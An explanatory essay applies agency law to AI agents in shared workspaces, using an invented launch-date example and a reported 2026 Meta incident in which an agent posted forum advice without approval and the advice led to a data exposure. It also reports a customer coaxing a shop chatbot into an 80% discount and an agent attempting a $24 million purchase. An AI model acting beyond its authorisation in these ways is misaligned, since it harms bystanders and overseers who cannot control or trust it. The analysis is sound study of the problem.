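# Which humans an AI agent acts for when one person summons it into another's workspace

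## Agency law and the summoned agent

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools and take steps on its own to carry out a task. Many people use agents privately, but companies also install them in shared places such as workplace chat channels, forums and software projects, where anyone present can summon one by typing its name. The agent then works among people who did not summon it and who may want different things from it.

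Agency law, the rules for people who act on behalf of others, developed from a similar problem among people. Barnes and Oldham, in *The Legal Foundations of Apparent Authority*, trace much of it to English courts of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Merchants then traded through brokers in distant markets, at first without a telegraph or railway to keep in touch with them, and courts had to decide when a broker's bargain bound the merchant.

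A small office example shows how the same problem arises with software. Ana works in marketing. She opens a chat channel that Ben's product team runs and finds a thread about the next release, in which some messages give the launch date as 3 June and others as 10 June. She tags the company's AI agent and writes "sort out the launch date". The AI agent has the technical means to do four things:

- read the thread and the documents linked in it;
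- reply in the thread;
- edit the roadmap, the page where Ben's team records what it will release and when;
- announce a date to the whole company.

Ana is the summoner, the person who calls the AI agent into the conversation. Ben's team is the host because it runs the channel. Everyone else who can read the channel or write in it is a participant. The company's IT department is the deployer because it installed the AI agent and gave it accounts and permissions. A saleswoman who never visits the channel but reads the announcement and promises a customer delivery on 10 June has none of these roles. In agency law, the principal is the person or organisation that an agent acts for and that may direct it. Agency law would call the saleswoman a third party, meaning anyone who deals with an agent without being its principal.

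Treating the user as the principal works well enough in a private chat, where one person writes the request, reads the answer, owns the files and lives with the result. In Ben's channel, those roles belong to different people. Ana typed the message, but the team owns the roadmap, the IT department controls the accounts, and the saleswoman will have to call her customer if the date is wrong. Calling Ana "the user" therefore doesn't settle whose wishes should decide whether the roadmap changes.

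### Who can be a principal

Agency law in the United States is mostly common law, which judges make case by case. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, condenses the cases into numbered rules called Restatements. In *An Overview of Agency Doctrine*, DeMott and Tan (2025) count three Restatements of Agency, beginning in 1933, and credit them with substantial influence. Courts rely heavily on Restatements, although they are not statutes. A federal appeals court, for example, applied the third Restatement as the federal common law of agency in a case described in the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third of Agency* (2018).

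The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) gives the wording of most of the rules that matter here. Under § 1.01, an agency relationship exists only if the principal "manifests assent" to the agent working for it and under its control, and the agent also assents. A manifestation is any word or conduct by which a principal shows what it wants or has allowed, so a wish that nobody could have observed does not count.

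Software is not an agent in this legal sense today. Kleinberger's law textbook (2011) excludes computer programs, and *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) quotes the Restatement's comment that programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". The rules are still useful as a source of liability for the people and companies behind an AI agent, to whom *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) would attribute its conduct. They are also useful as a model for how the agent should behave. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) uses them this way, treating agency law as a list of goals to meet and harms to avoid.

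Used as a model, § 1.01 distinguishes between the people in the channel. Ana clearly manifested assent by asking. She also has some control, which a comment quoted by Desai and Riedl defines as the continuing capacity to assess the agent's performance, give it instructions and end the relationship. She can read the answer, correct it and tell the AI agent to stop.

The IT department also has a claim, on the company's behalf, because it chose to install the AI agent and can change its settings or switch it off. Ana could give the agent instructions without being a principal. Under § 8.09 of the Restatement, an agent must follow lawful instructions from the principal and from "persons designated by the principal". A manager who tells a new assistant to help anyone in marketing has designated the marketing staff in this way. On that reading, the company is the principal, and Ana's instructions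 have whatever authority the company has given them. The Restatement also provides for an agent with several principals at once, which matters most where the AI agent has its own accounts.

Ben's team can perhaps remove the AI agent from the channel, but that power is different from the power to direct its work. If Ben has merely tolerated the agent's presence, he has not shown that it may act for his team.

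Whom the AI agent acts for can therefore change from one act to the next. When it reads the thread to answer Ana's question, or replies with what the thread contains, it acts for Ana, or for the company at Ana's direction. The roadmap is the team's own record of its plans, so a new date there is a statement by the team. A company-wide announcement would commit the team, and arguably the whole company. Ana can ask for either the edit or the announcement, but whether she can give the assent each one needs depends on her position in the company, which the agent can't learn from the words "sort out the launch date".

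### Actual authority: what the agent reasonably believes

Once there is a principal, the next question is how far the agent's permission extends. Under § 2.01, actual authority is the permission an agent reasonably believes it has because of the principal's conduct. The principal must have directed that conduct at the agent, so a colleague's rumour that the principal would be pleased does not suffice.

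The agent's belief must also be real and reasonable. Open Casebook's *Agency*, which is free teaching material, includes a problem from the Restatement that isolates the first requirement. Pat, a photographer, lets her business manager, Anne, endorse and deposit cheques from publishers. From what Pat has told her, Anne believes that she may do this and nothing more. Anne then endorses a cheque with a printed term on the back, under which whoever endorses it releases all claims against the publisher. *Agency* gives no answer, but under § 2.01 it seems fairly clear that Anne had no actual authority to give up Pat's claims, because she did not believe that she had it.

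The problem is useful for thinking about software too, since a permitted act can have a second effect that is easy to miss. Suppose the chat system automatically notifies every department whenever someone changes a date on the roadmap. An AI agent that corrects a date on the page would then also announce it to every department, and permission to make the correction does not settle whether the agent may announce the date.

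Section 2.02 covers actions "designated or implied in the principal's manifestations", together with acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Open Casebook distinguishes express authority, which covers what the principal told the agent to do, from implied authority, which covers whatever else the task needs or ordinarily involves. A driver told to take a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's account, but not a games console. An auctioneer whose client has asked for a sale may accept bids, because that is how auctioneers sell things.

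Circumstances can extend implied authority considerably. Desai and Riedl cite *Castillo v. Case Farms of Ohio* (1999), in which a court held that authority to recruit and hire workers for a remote chicken-processing plant included authority to deal with their housing and transport. The court might well have decided differently if the employer had been in a large city.

Section 2.02 also sets an order of interpretation, which is the part most directly usable for an AI agent. If the agent knows what the principal means by certain words, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the test is how a reasonable person in the agent's position would understand the words, given the context, the circumstances known to the agent, and the agent's duty of loyalty to the principal. If Ana has used "sort out" ten times before, each time to mean "find out and tell me", and the AI agent has a record of those requests,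 then that is what she has asked for now. The duty of loyalty also rules out some readings. A vendor that charges by the action benefits from a broad reading of "sort out", and a loyal agent would give that interest no weight.

In Desai and Riedl's own example, an employer hands an assistant a document at three in the afternoon that must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The employer says it is urgent and picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. Desai and Riedl conclude that the assistant probably had implied authority to choose the most expensive service, given the urgency, the lack of direction and how common FedEx is. Under the comments to § 2.02, a principal who gives an agent broad discretion bears the risk of later regretting the agent's choice,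 as long as the agent uses that discretion reasonably.

Ana's request is as brief as the assistant's errand, but two differences call for more caution. The assistant spent the employer's own money, so the person who gave the vague instruction bore the loss if the assistant misread it, whereas a wrong entry on the roadmap would affect Ben's team, who gave no instruction. The employer was also busy on the phone, while Ana has only just posted her message and is probably still looking at the thread. She could answer a question in a few seconds, which makes it harder to call a guess reasonable.

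On the bare facts, the AI agent has implied authority from Ana to read the thread, provided that she may read the channel herself, because every plausible meaning of "sort out the launch date" requires it. Its authority to reply there is nearly as clear, because she asked in the thread and presumably expects her answer there, though the content of the reply matters. Her request clearly covers "The thread gives both 3 June and 10 June; Ben, which is right?" It also covers "The launch is on 10 June" if the thread shows that Ben has already settled the date. If he has not, the same sentence is a decision about the launch, and Ana's message gives the AI agent little reason to believe that it may make that decision.

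Editing the roadmap is the hard case. If "sort out" means "make the records agree", Ana wants the edit. But an agent's authority comes from its principal, and Ana can hardly hand over more than she has. Wu draws on the legal scholar Orin Kerr for a stricter rule, that someone allowed to use another person's account gets narrower rights than the account holder, limited to the task. An AI agent acting for Ana may therefore change the roadmap only if she may, and only as far as this errand requires. Her permission is less clear if the page is open to every employee only because nobody locked it. Ana can then technically edit the page, but Ben's team has never told her that she may set its dates.

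A history of similar edits could change the answer. Under the comments to § 2.02, one factor in whether an agent understood its principal reasonably is whether the principal "knew of prior similar actions by the agent and acquiesced in ...". DeMott, who was the Reporter, or chief drafter, of the third Restatement, quotes this passage in *Ratification*. If the AI agent has corrected the roadmap after such threads all spring, and Ben has watched without complaint, it has some ground to believe that his team accepts these corrections. Without such a history, the agent would do better to propose the edit in the thread and leave the page alone.

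Announcing a date to the whole company is the step furthest from what Ana asked for. She can get her date without it, and readers will have made plans before anyone can correct a mistake. Another problem in Open Casebook is similar. The head of a family has authority from her relatives to settle a lawsuit with a tenant who cuts timber on the family's jointly owned land, and the question is whether that authority alone allows her to transfer the land to the tenant. A transfer might well end the dispute, but it would be strange to infer permission for it from permission to settle, because it disposes of something far larger than the dispute. Announcing a date similarly goes far beyond answering a question about it. If Ana had written "sort out the launch date and tell everyone", she would have expressly authorized the announcement, but the problem of whose date it is would remain.

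### Apparent authority: what the third party reasonably believes

The saleswoman who read the announcement does not know about Ana's message. She relied on a date she saw where the company posts official dates. Actual authority does not help her, because it depends on exchanges between the principal and the agent that she never saw.

Courts once handled such cases by sorting agents into types. In *Fenn v. Harrison* (1790), which Barnes and Oldham discuss, Justice Buller held that a general agent, such as a merchant's representative abroad, could bind the principal by its acts. An agent appointed for one limited purpose could not bind the principal when it exceeded its powers, because otherwise "one man may bind another against his consent". An AI agent that a company installs to help everybody with everything looks like the first type, and Ana's errand looks like the second. The old classification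 does not settle which description applies. The doctrine of apparent authority, which took shape in the nineteenth century, is more helpful because it starts from what the outsider could see.

Under § 2.03, apparent authority exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone has authority to act for a principal "and that belief is traceable to the principal's manifestations". As with actual authority, the principal's conduct must give rise to the belief, but here the third party's belief matters, not the agent's. A principal can therefore be responsible for an act that the agent knew was forbidden.

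Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) illustrates this with a petrol station. Richard, the owner, lets Paul sell petrol but forbids him to sell air fresheners and other car-care goods. Richard tells a customer, Jess, that Paul can help her with anything she needs. If Paul then agrees to sell Jess two air fresheners, Richard is probably bound, because what he said gave her reason to believe Paul could sell them. If Paul signs a contract to sell her the whole station and its land, Richard is probably not bound, because hardly anyone would believe a shop attendant could do that. Jake, who has never worked there, buys the uniform online and wears it to the station. A customer might reasonably take Jake for staff, but Richard owes that customer nothing, because Richard did nothing to cause the mistake.

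Jake's case is the relevant one for AI agents, which can easily write "on behalf of the product team." Those words alone give the AI agent no apparent authority from Ben's team. But DeMott and Tan note that an agent's own conduct can count toward apparent authority if the principal has made the agent the third party's sole point of contact. A team that sends every question about dates to an AI agent and answers none itself comes close to doing this.

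A principal's inaction can also create apparent authority, according to a comment that DeMott quotes, if it gives a third party reason to believe that the principal "intentionally acquiesces in the agent's representations or actions". Separately, under § 2.05, a person who never held anyone out as an agent can still be liable to someone who suffered a loss by relying on the appearance of agency, if the person caused that belief intentionally or carelessly, or knew of it and took no reasonable steps to correct it. If Ben sees the saleswoman quote the wrong date to a customer and says nothing, he faces a risk of liability that he did not face when the AI agent posted the date.

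Under § 3.11, ending an agent's actual authority does not by itself end its apparent authority, which lasts as long as a third party can reasonably believe the agent still has actual authority. If the IT department stops the AI agent from handling launch dates but leaves a note at the top of the channel inviting people to ask the agent about them, readers may reasonably go on trusting its answers.

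Across the four acts, apparent authority is strongest roughly where the AI agent's permission is weakest. Nobody relies on the agent's silent reading, so apparent authority doesn't arise there. Participants in the thread can scroll up and see that someone from marketing asked the question, so they have little reason to think that the reply comes from Ben's team, unless Ben has said something like "ask the assistant, it knows our dates". A changed roadmap is more persuasive because it is the team's official page. If the team gave the AI agent the right to edit it, a colleague who trusts the page is trusting something that the team did. The announcement, for which the agent had the weakest permission, is the most persuasive, because it appears in an official channel, from an account to which the company gave posting rights, with no trace of Ana's request attached.

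These uses of the rule are analogies, because apparent authority concerns a principal's legal relations, and a wrong date that circulates among colleagues may have no legal consequences. Consequences are more likely if the date reaches someone outside, such as the saleswoman's customer. The distinction between the two beliefs is still useful where nobody will sue. An AI agent that asks only whether Ana would approve is considering its actual authority but overlooking everyone else who will read the result.

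### Ratification: what the principal accepts afterwards

Suppose the AI agent oversteps by posting 10 June to the whole company, and Ben reads the post and replies "Confirmed, thanks". Section 4.01 of the Restatement, as the American Law Institute quotes it, calls this ratification, "the affirmance of a prior act done by another". The act then has the same effect as if the agent had had actual authority from the start. Ratification depends on the principal's own knowledge and choice, shown by conduct after the act, rather than on what the agent or the third party believed. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.7 Ratification* requires "a conscious and affirmative decision to approve", made with full knowledge of the relevant events. Several further conditions become important when an agent publishes something for a person who stays in the background.

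The approval has to come from the right person. If Ana answers the announcement with a thumbs-up, she accepts it only on her own behalf. The date belonged to Ben's team, so it still needs their approval. Likewise, her satisfaction with the roadmap edit does not settle whether the edit should stand. An AI agent that treats the summoner's thanks as a sign that all is well would regularly be wrong, since the summoner is usually the first to respond and often the only one.

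Among the four acts, reading gains least from later approval. Ben can say that he does not mind, but if the thread held something Ana should not have seen, she still knows it. He can easily ratify a reply that states a date by agreeing with it in the same thread. It is harder to tell whether he has ratified the roadmap change. If he sees the new date and builds his next plan on it, one can fairly infer that he accepts it. If he has not opened the page since the change, his silence is not evidence of acceptance. An edit history that shows no objection looks the same in both cases.

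DeMott points out that a principal may ratify an act simply to avoid the greater loss that would follow from refusing. Ben might have preferred 3 June, or no announcement yet, but let the announced date of 10 June stand because a public correction would make his team look disorganised. The company then has its launch date, but the AI agent still has no good evidence that Ben's team wants it to announce dates, and it would be a mistake for the agent to treat his reply as permission to do so again.

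## Whether agency law fits software

All these rules assume that the agent is a person. A human assistant who oversteps can lose a job, pay damages or explain in court what he believed, but the AI agent in Ben's channel can do none of this. Legal scholars therefore disagree about how much of agency law is still useful when the agent is software.

Desai and Riedl are fairly optimistic about applying agency law to software, because they borrow the law's aims without its mechanisms. Developers commonly train language models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Desai and Riedl argue that this list omits two concerns of agency law: loyalty to the principal, which the law requires, and disclosure to third parties, which it only encourages. Suppose a user asks for a record player under $450. The AI agent buys one for $350 from a shop that pays its developer a commission, although another shop sells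 the same model for $300. The purchase is within budget and involves no outright lie, but a human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty. Disclosure is also missing from computer science's standard theory of agents, which describes an agent, an objective and an environment but no third parties. In Ben's channel, everyone except Ana would be part of the environment.

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses agency law mainly to find where problems will arise. The central example is a user who gives an AI agent $100,000 to invest and asks it to earn $1 million within months through online retail. The user doesn't specify which platform to use, what to sell, whom to sell it to or how to advertise. Human agents face such gaps all the time, and the law expects them to interpret what the principal wants and sometimes to ask. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*,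 similarly compare implied authority with what computer scientists call an incomplete objective, a goal whose author could not list every unwanted way of reaching it.

Kolt also points out that researchers have mostly tried to make one AI agent serve one person, while agency law has long had rules for coprincipals, people who jointly appoint the same agent. Those rules would help if Ana and Ben had set up the AI agent together, but they help less when Ana summons it and Ben finds it in his channel.

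*Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, warns that the person who types a request to an AI agent may not be its principal. It contrasts the simple line from principal to agent to third party with the several parties that steer an AI agent: the company that trained the model, the company that runs it, the developer who added instructions, and the user. A traveller who tells an airline's own AI agent to book a cheap flight is at best a third party dealing with the airline. If a literary agency uses AI to pitch an author's manuscripts, the author's agent is the agency, not the AI.

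This is a good reason not to assume that Ana is the principal, but a weaker reason to abandon agency law, because human arrangements can be just as unclear. Kolt quotes a comment in the Restatement that "the same actor may occupy different roles at successive points" in one interaction. An estate agent who shows a buyer round a house and then helps with the mortgage can leave everyone unsure whom he works for.

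*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a survey of the field, describes two proposals to change the law. One would amend agency law to recognise computer programs as agents. The other would treat programs as "legal actors" that have duties without being legal persons.

### Consent, loyalty, assets and belief

Agency requires the agent's assent, which software cannot give. Section 1.04 of the Restatement also limits the role to individuals, organisations, governments and other entities that can hold rights and owe obligations. Desai and Riedl accept the objection and conclude that agency law cannot explain the basis of the relationship between a person and a program.

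But the agent's assent matters chiefly because someone who acts for another person takes on duties and the risk of a lawsuit, and it would be unfair to impose these without their agreement. Nobody needs the AI agent's agreement before telling it to leave the roadmap alone. The assent that creates permission comes from the principal, which is still a person or company that can agree in writing, nod or refuse. The objection therefore rules out treating the AI agent as a disloyal employee, but it doesn't affect whether Ben's team ever showed that it wanted the edit.

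The duty of loyalty is harder to apply to software. A principal can sue a disloyal human agent for breach of fiduciary duty, the legal duty to put the principal's interests first, but has no such claim against a program. *Agents Aren't Agents* adds that an AI agent could not give undivided loyalty anyway, because several companies have set rules for it before anyone uses it. Desai and Riedl cite the example of OpenAI's February 2025 specification for how its models should behave, which ranks the platform's instructions above those from developers, and developers' instructions above those from users. A shop's assistant may therefore steer a customer away from a competitor's products. They write that, in legal terms, such a system would be the agent of the company that deployed it.

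One reply is that the company behind the software can owe the duty instead. *Agents Aren't Agents* itself argues that the provider should count as the agent and take full responsibility for what the software does. But it also explains that the duty may be worth little in practice, because providers can narrow it by contract and users routinely accept the terms without any power to bargain. The law forbids such narrowing in some professions, but not for most of the work that people give to AI agents, such as managing email.

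Desai and Riedl reply that loyalty should be a goal of training, which would deal with the commission on the record player. In a shared workspace, though, complete loyalty to the summoner would be a defect. An AI agent that served only Ana's interests would change Ben's page whenever this helped her and no lock stopped it. A human agent's loyalty to Ana would not protect Ben either, and he relies instead on the limits of her authority.

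The lack of assets removes most of the law's usual sanctions. Riedl and Desai describe a human agent who may spend up to $100 on a delivery and spends $150. If that exceeds the agent's authority, the agent owes the extra $50. An AI agent has no $50. Kolt goes through the usual remedies and finds problems with each:

- Pay and penalties do not motivate software that places no value on money. Kolt cites Matthew Oliver's argument that programming it to care about its own resources would create the very conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve.
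- Supervision is expensive when the agent works faster than people can read, and checking every step defeats the purpose of delegating.
- Dismissal, fines and disgrace deter people who fear them. An owner can switch an AI agent off, but that may be costly if the business depends on it.

Kolt adds that incentives often address the wrong problem, because an AI agent is more likely to fail through incompetence than through self-interest.

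Desai and Riedl answer that software allows controls that work before the act and do not depend on fear. An AI agent usually affects other systems through APIs, interfaces that accept requests in a fixed form, and those systems can refuse its requests. In their example, a historian asks an AI agent to acquire any references on an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. The agent finds a rare book that two sellers' pricing programs have pushed up to $24 million and tries to buy it. The card company declines the payment because it exceeds her credit limit.

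This is convincing for purchases because the card company has its own reason to refuse and a credit limit to check the request against. The roadmap has no similar limit. If any employee can edit the page, an AI agent working through Ana's account can easily change the date, and nothing in the software would stop it. The agent can message the whole company just as easily. For speech and shared records, technical limits help only if somebody has thought to set them.

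The remaining objection concerns actual authority, which depends on what the agent reasonably believes. Kolt says that what an AI agent knows, and whether it reports that knowledge accurately, are open scientific questions. If Ben asks the AI agent afterwards why it changed the page, its answer may sound plausible but have little to do with what caused the edit.

Half of the legal test still applies to AI agents. Whether a belief is reasonable depends on the circumstances, and a reviewer can reconstruct those from the request, the thread and the records the AI agent had, then judge what a competent assistant would have concluded. Kolt cites the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin for a similar approach to liability, which applies objective standards to AI agents that lack intentions. The other half, which concerns what the agent actually believed, mostly can't be applied. The nearest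 substitute is a log made before the act. If the AI agent noted there that the page belonged to another team and then edited it anyway, its operators would struggle to defend the edit as an honest misunderstanding.

Apparent authority does not have this problem, because it depends on the third party's belief. The saleswoman can say what she thought when she read the announcement, and a court can judge whether her belief was reasonable, as it would if a person had posted it.

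### Software as its user's tool

An older view avoids these difficulties by denying that the software is an agent. In a 2006 article that Kolt cites, DeMott compared such programs to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. On this view, an AI agent's acts are those of the person using it, just as a letter typed on a typewriter is the typist's.

American commercial law took a similar approach. Under Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, two parties' programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The Act calls these programs "electronic agents" but treats them as instruments of the people who use them. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) reports that 49 US states have adopted the Act, and that it can also relieve a person who makes a mistake while dealing with a program that offers no reasonable way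 to correct the mistake.

The tool view treats the AI agent's edit as Ana's edit, which has the advantage that Ben can take the matter up with her and she can't blame the machine. But Kolt considers the comparison with simple machines out of date, and Ana's message shows why. A fax machine just sends the page it is given, while the AI agent has to decide whether "sort out the launch date" is a question or an order to change the roadmap. If Ana meant only to ask, calling the edit her own act blames her without explaining what the AI agent should have done.

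It is also unclear whose tool the agent is, since Ana, the IT department and the vendor all shape what it does, whereas one person generally makes all the choices with a typewriter. The tool view is therefore a sound starting point for liability, but it needs something like the rules on authority to distinguish between these people and to interpret a vague request.

### What courts made of chatbots

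The best-known ruling on a chatbot's statements, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. In 2022 the airline's chatbot told a customer that he could travel first and apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. He did so, submitting a death certificate, but the airline refused because its actual policy did not allow claims made after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected that argument and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, regardless of who or what produced it.

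Hinojosa explains in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* that the customer won on negligent misrepresentation rather than agency. Negligent misrepresentation makes a business liable if it does not take reasonable care that its statements are accurate and someone suffers a loss by relying on them. Agency came up only in the airline's losing argument, and the tribunal never had to decide what the chatbot had permission to say.

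Hinojosa argues that courts should use apparent authority in such cases, because a company gives the chatbot its brand and an official customer-service role, and the customer cannot check a promise when relying on it. This seems right for a plain answer about fares. It is less persuasive for another case Hinojosa discusses, which a small British business owner described on social media in February 2026. A customer reportedly spent an hour persuading the shop's chatbot to create a discount and keep raising it, until it produced a code for 80% off. The customer then placed an order worth thousands of pounds, which the owner cancelled. Apparent authority protects reasonable belief, and someone who had to persuade a chatbot for an hour has good reason to doubt that the owner would agree to the discount.

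Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) report in *Law at the Speed of AI* that a federal court in California applied agency law in *Mobley v. Workday* (2024). The claim was that Workday, which supplies AI software for screening job applicants, had acted as an employer's agent. The alleged agent was therefore the company, not its software, which fits the argument in *Agents Aren't Agents* that the provider should be treated as the agent. However, the ruling only let the claim proceed.

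Two prominent 2026 cases rely on law other than agency law. Amazon's preliminary injunction against the AI company Perplexity, granted in March, is based on a statute about access to computers. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November, alleges inadequate safeguards and misleading public statements about safety.

*Moffatt* is reassuring for the saleswoman's customer, because a company will find it hard to disown a wrong date it publishes through an AI agent. The case helps Ben much less, because the tribunal did not have to choose between a summoner, a host and a deployer. Air Canada owned the website, deployed the chatbot and set the fare policy.

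### Replacing appearances with proof

South and colleagues propose a way to make such roles visible. An AI agent would carry a digital credential that shows who sent it and what that person allowed, and the service it deals with could check this before letting it act. The scheme extends OpenID Connect and OAuth 2.0, existing standards for logging in and for giving one online service access to data held by another. For Ana's request, it would work roughly as follows:

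1. Ana logs in with an identity provider, such as the company's own login service or Google. The provider issues an ID token, a signed digital record of who she is.
2. She registers the AI agent with the provider, or the vendor does this for her in the background. The AI agent gets its own token, with a unique identifier and perhaps a description of its abilities and limits.
3. Ana signs a delegation token. It refers to the other two tokens, lists what the AI agent may do for her, and gives an expiry date or a way to check whether she has withdrawn permission.
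4. The AI agent presents these tokens to the roadmap software. The software verifies them through the identity provider, compares the requested edit with the listed permissions, and allows or refuses it. It can also keep a record for later review.

The list of permissions is the difficult part. South and colleagues distinguish between limits on tasks, such as drafting a report, and limits on resources, such as a folder or a database. They recommend relying mainly on resource limits, because ordinary software can enforce them even if someone tricks the language model. The user would describe the limits in plain words, a model would turn them into formal rules, and the user would check the result. This could easily produce a rule that the AI agent may read the roadmap but not edit it, but it would be harder to produce a rule that the agent may state a launch date only if Ben has settled it.

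The legal advantage of checking agents' credentials automatically is that third parties would no longer have to judge by appearances. The doctrine of apparent authority exists partly because checking every agent used to be impractical, and South and colleagues argue that automatic checks would reduce the need for it. That is plausible where one program deals with another. The saleswoman, however, sees only a post in an official channel. Unless the post shows that Ana requested it and that the product team has not approved it, she must still judge by appearances.

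The proposal does less for a host who never agreed. In the usual example of OAuth, a traveller lets a calendar service read an itinerary held by an airline, and can give that permission because the itinerary is their own. Ana's token concerns a page that belongs to Ben's team, so it proves that she sent the AI agent but not that the team accepts the edit. Blycha and colleagues point out more generally that current protocols can show that an AI agent had technical authorisation, but not under what legal authority it acted or whether anyone validly granted that authority.

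Knowing who sent the AI agent still gives the host a better way to refuse. South and colleagues suggest that websites could direct AI agents to a separate entrance, or admit only those linked to a verified person. Ben's team could similarly let colleagues edit the roadmap but require its own approval for any edit that arrives with a delegation token. The team would have to make that rule in advance, and the roadmap software would have to enforce it. If Ben has never thought about AI agents editing the page, the software will save the new date because the token from an employee is valid and no rule forbids the change.

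## Meta's internal forum: an analysis posted without approval

Ana's request is invented, but in March 2026 an engineer at Meta gave an AI agent a similarly brief task. The agent posted an answer without the engineer's approval, and a security incident followed. The Information first reported the incident, drawing on internal messages and Meta's incident report.

### What happened and what remains unclear

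An employee posted a technical question on an internal discussion forum, and an engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyse it. The agent was similar to OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents that act on their own. It analysed the question and posted advice on the forum, and the employee who had asked the question followed it. The advice was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers could access company and user data they had no permission to see. Meta rated the incident Sev 1, the second-highest level on its internal scale.

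The incident happened the week before the press reported it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* dates it to 18 March, which is roughly when the press reports appeared. Meta confirmed the incident and said that "no user data was mishandled". According to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, a source also said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

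Press accounts agree that the agent posted without the engineer's approval, but they are less clear about what the engineer wanted. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) first states that the reply was meant only for the employee who requested it, then adds that it is unclear whether that employee planned to post it publicly. Both could be true if the engineer expected to see the reply first and had not decided whether to post it. Engadget reports more narrowly that the engineer did not direct the agent to reply.

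It is also unclear how much of the damage the post caused. Engadget, citing Meta's internal report, writes that other, unspecified issues contributed to the breach. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) attributes a similar point to an employee who spoke to The Information. Bad advice on a forum shouldn't normally be enough to expose sensitive data, so some other safeguard probably failed or was missing.

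Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, put the responsibility mainly on the person who followed the advice, telling The Verge that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question" and that better checks by that person would have prevented the incident. The first claim is accurate if "action" means changing a computer system, because a human made the change. But posting to a forum is also an action, and the engineer had not approved it.

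### Whether permission to analyse includes permission to answer

Meta ran the forum and the agent, so it was both host and deployer. The engineer was the summoner and, like Ana, had at least some claim to be the principal. The asker, the employee who had posted the question, was a participant. This case is simpler than Ben's roadmap in one respect, because someone who posts a question on a forum wants replies. But only the engineer or Meta, not the asker, could give the agent permission to answer on the engineer's behalf.

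A wish the engineer never conveyed to the agent could not give or withdraw permission to post, so the uncertainty about the engineer's intentions matters less than it seems. The request clearly covered reading the thread, which the agent had to do to analyse the question, and showing the engineer the result. The task did not require posting, because the analysis was complete once the engineer had it.

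Posting was arguably still incidental to the request, since people usually analyse a colleague's question in order to answer it. If the engineer had asked a human co-worker to take a look, the co-worker might well have replied in the thread, and nobody would have called the reply unauthorised.

But the co-worker would have been giving their own opinion under their own name, which any employee may do on the forum without the engineer's permission. An AI agent cannot take responsibility for an opinion as the co-worker could, so a person or the company has to answer for anything it posts. The engineer might also have wanted the analysis for another reason, such as deciding whether to reply at all. The agent could have settled the matter in seconds by asking the engineer, "Shall I post this?" On the reported facts, it probably had authority to analyse the question and report back, but not to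 publish its answer.

Different wording could have changed that result. The Verge does not quote the engineer's request, but the range of possibilities is easy to illustrate:

| If the engineer had written | The agent could reasonably have |
|---|---|
| "Analyse this question" | shown the engineer its analysis |
| "What would you tell them?" | suggested an answer to the engineer |
| "Draft a reply" | written the post and left it unsent |
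| "Can you help them with this?" | asked whether to reply in the thread |
| "Answer this for me" | posted a reply |

Even the last request would not have covered every reply. Permission to answer a technical question does not obviously extend to presenting untested steps as a known solution, particularly if those steps affect access to sensitive data.

Common practice at Meta gives the agent's side more support. The Jerusalem Post reported that Meta employees had a personal agent called My Claw, which could search their chats and work files and handle basic communications for them. A news report quoted in Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Is Building an AI Agent To Help Him Be CEO* described such agents talking to colleagues, or to colleagues' agents, on their users' behalf. It also mentioned an internal message board group where employees' agents talked to each other.

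The engineer's tool may have been My Claw. If so, the agent had some reason to believe Meta employees accept messages from one another's agents. But "basic communications" sounds more like asking a colleague for a document than advising one on a change to a live system. The Jerusalem Post also reported that the use of AI had become a factor in performance reviews. That gives employees a reason to hand work to an agent, but the agent can't conclude from it that they want to publish its work without reading it.

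The tool's usual behaviour may be better evidence than company custom of whether the engineer permitted the post. If the tool had always posted its answers to forum questions, and the engineer knew this, using it again without further instructions would suggest that the engineer accepted a public reply. If it normally showed its results only to the person who asked, the engineer had no reason to write "don't post this". The Verge's statement that the reply was meant only for the requester may describe how the tool was supposed to work, which would be fairly strong evidence against permission to post.

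The agent's technical ability to post proves much less about what the engineer wanted. An agent can have abilities that its user never knowingly granted, as Meta's later consumer agent, Muse, did. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes an employee whose Muse reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, a messaging app, although she was sure she had not given it access to other apps. A colleague replied that Muse had permission to read notifications by default on Android phones. Likewise, a forum tool's default ability to post shows only what its developers made possible, not what a particular engineer wants.

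### What the asker could conclude from the post

The asker could be misled without knowing any of this. Apparent authority depends on whether something Meta or the engineer had done gave the asker good reason to believe that one of them had approved the reply.

The engineer had probably done little that the asker could see. If the agent's reply appeared under the engineer's name, the asker could reasonably assume that the engineer had chosen to send it, because people normally control what goes out under their own names. If it appeared under the agent's name, the asker might not have known that the engineer was involved.

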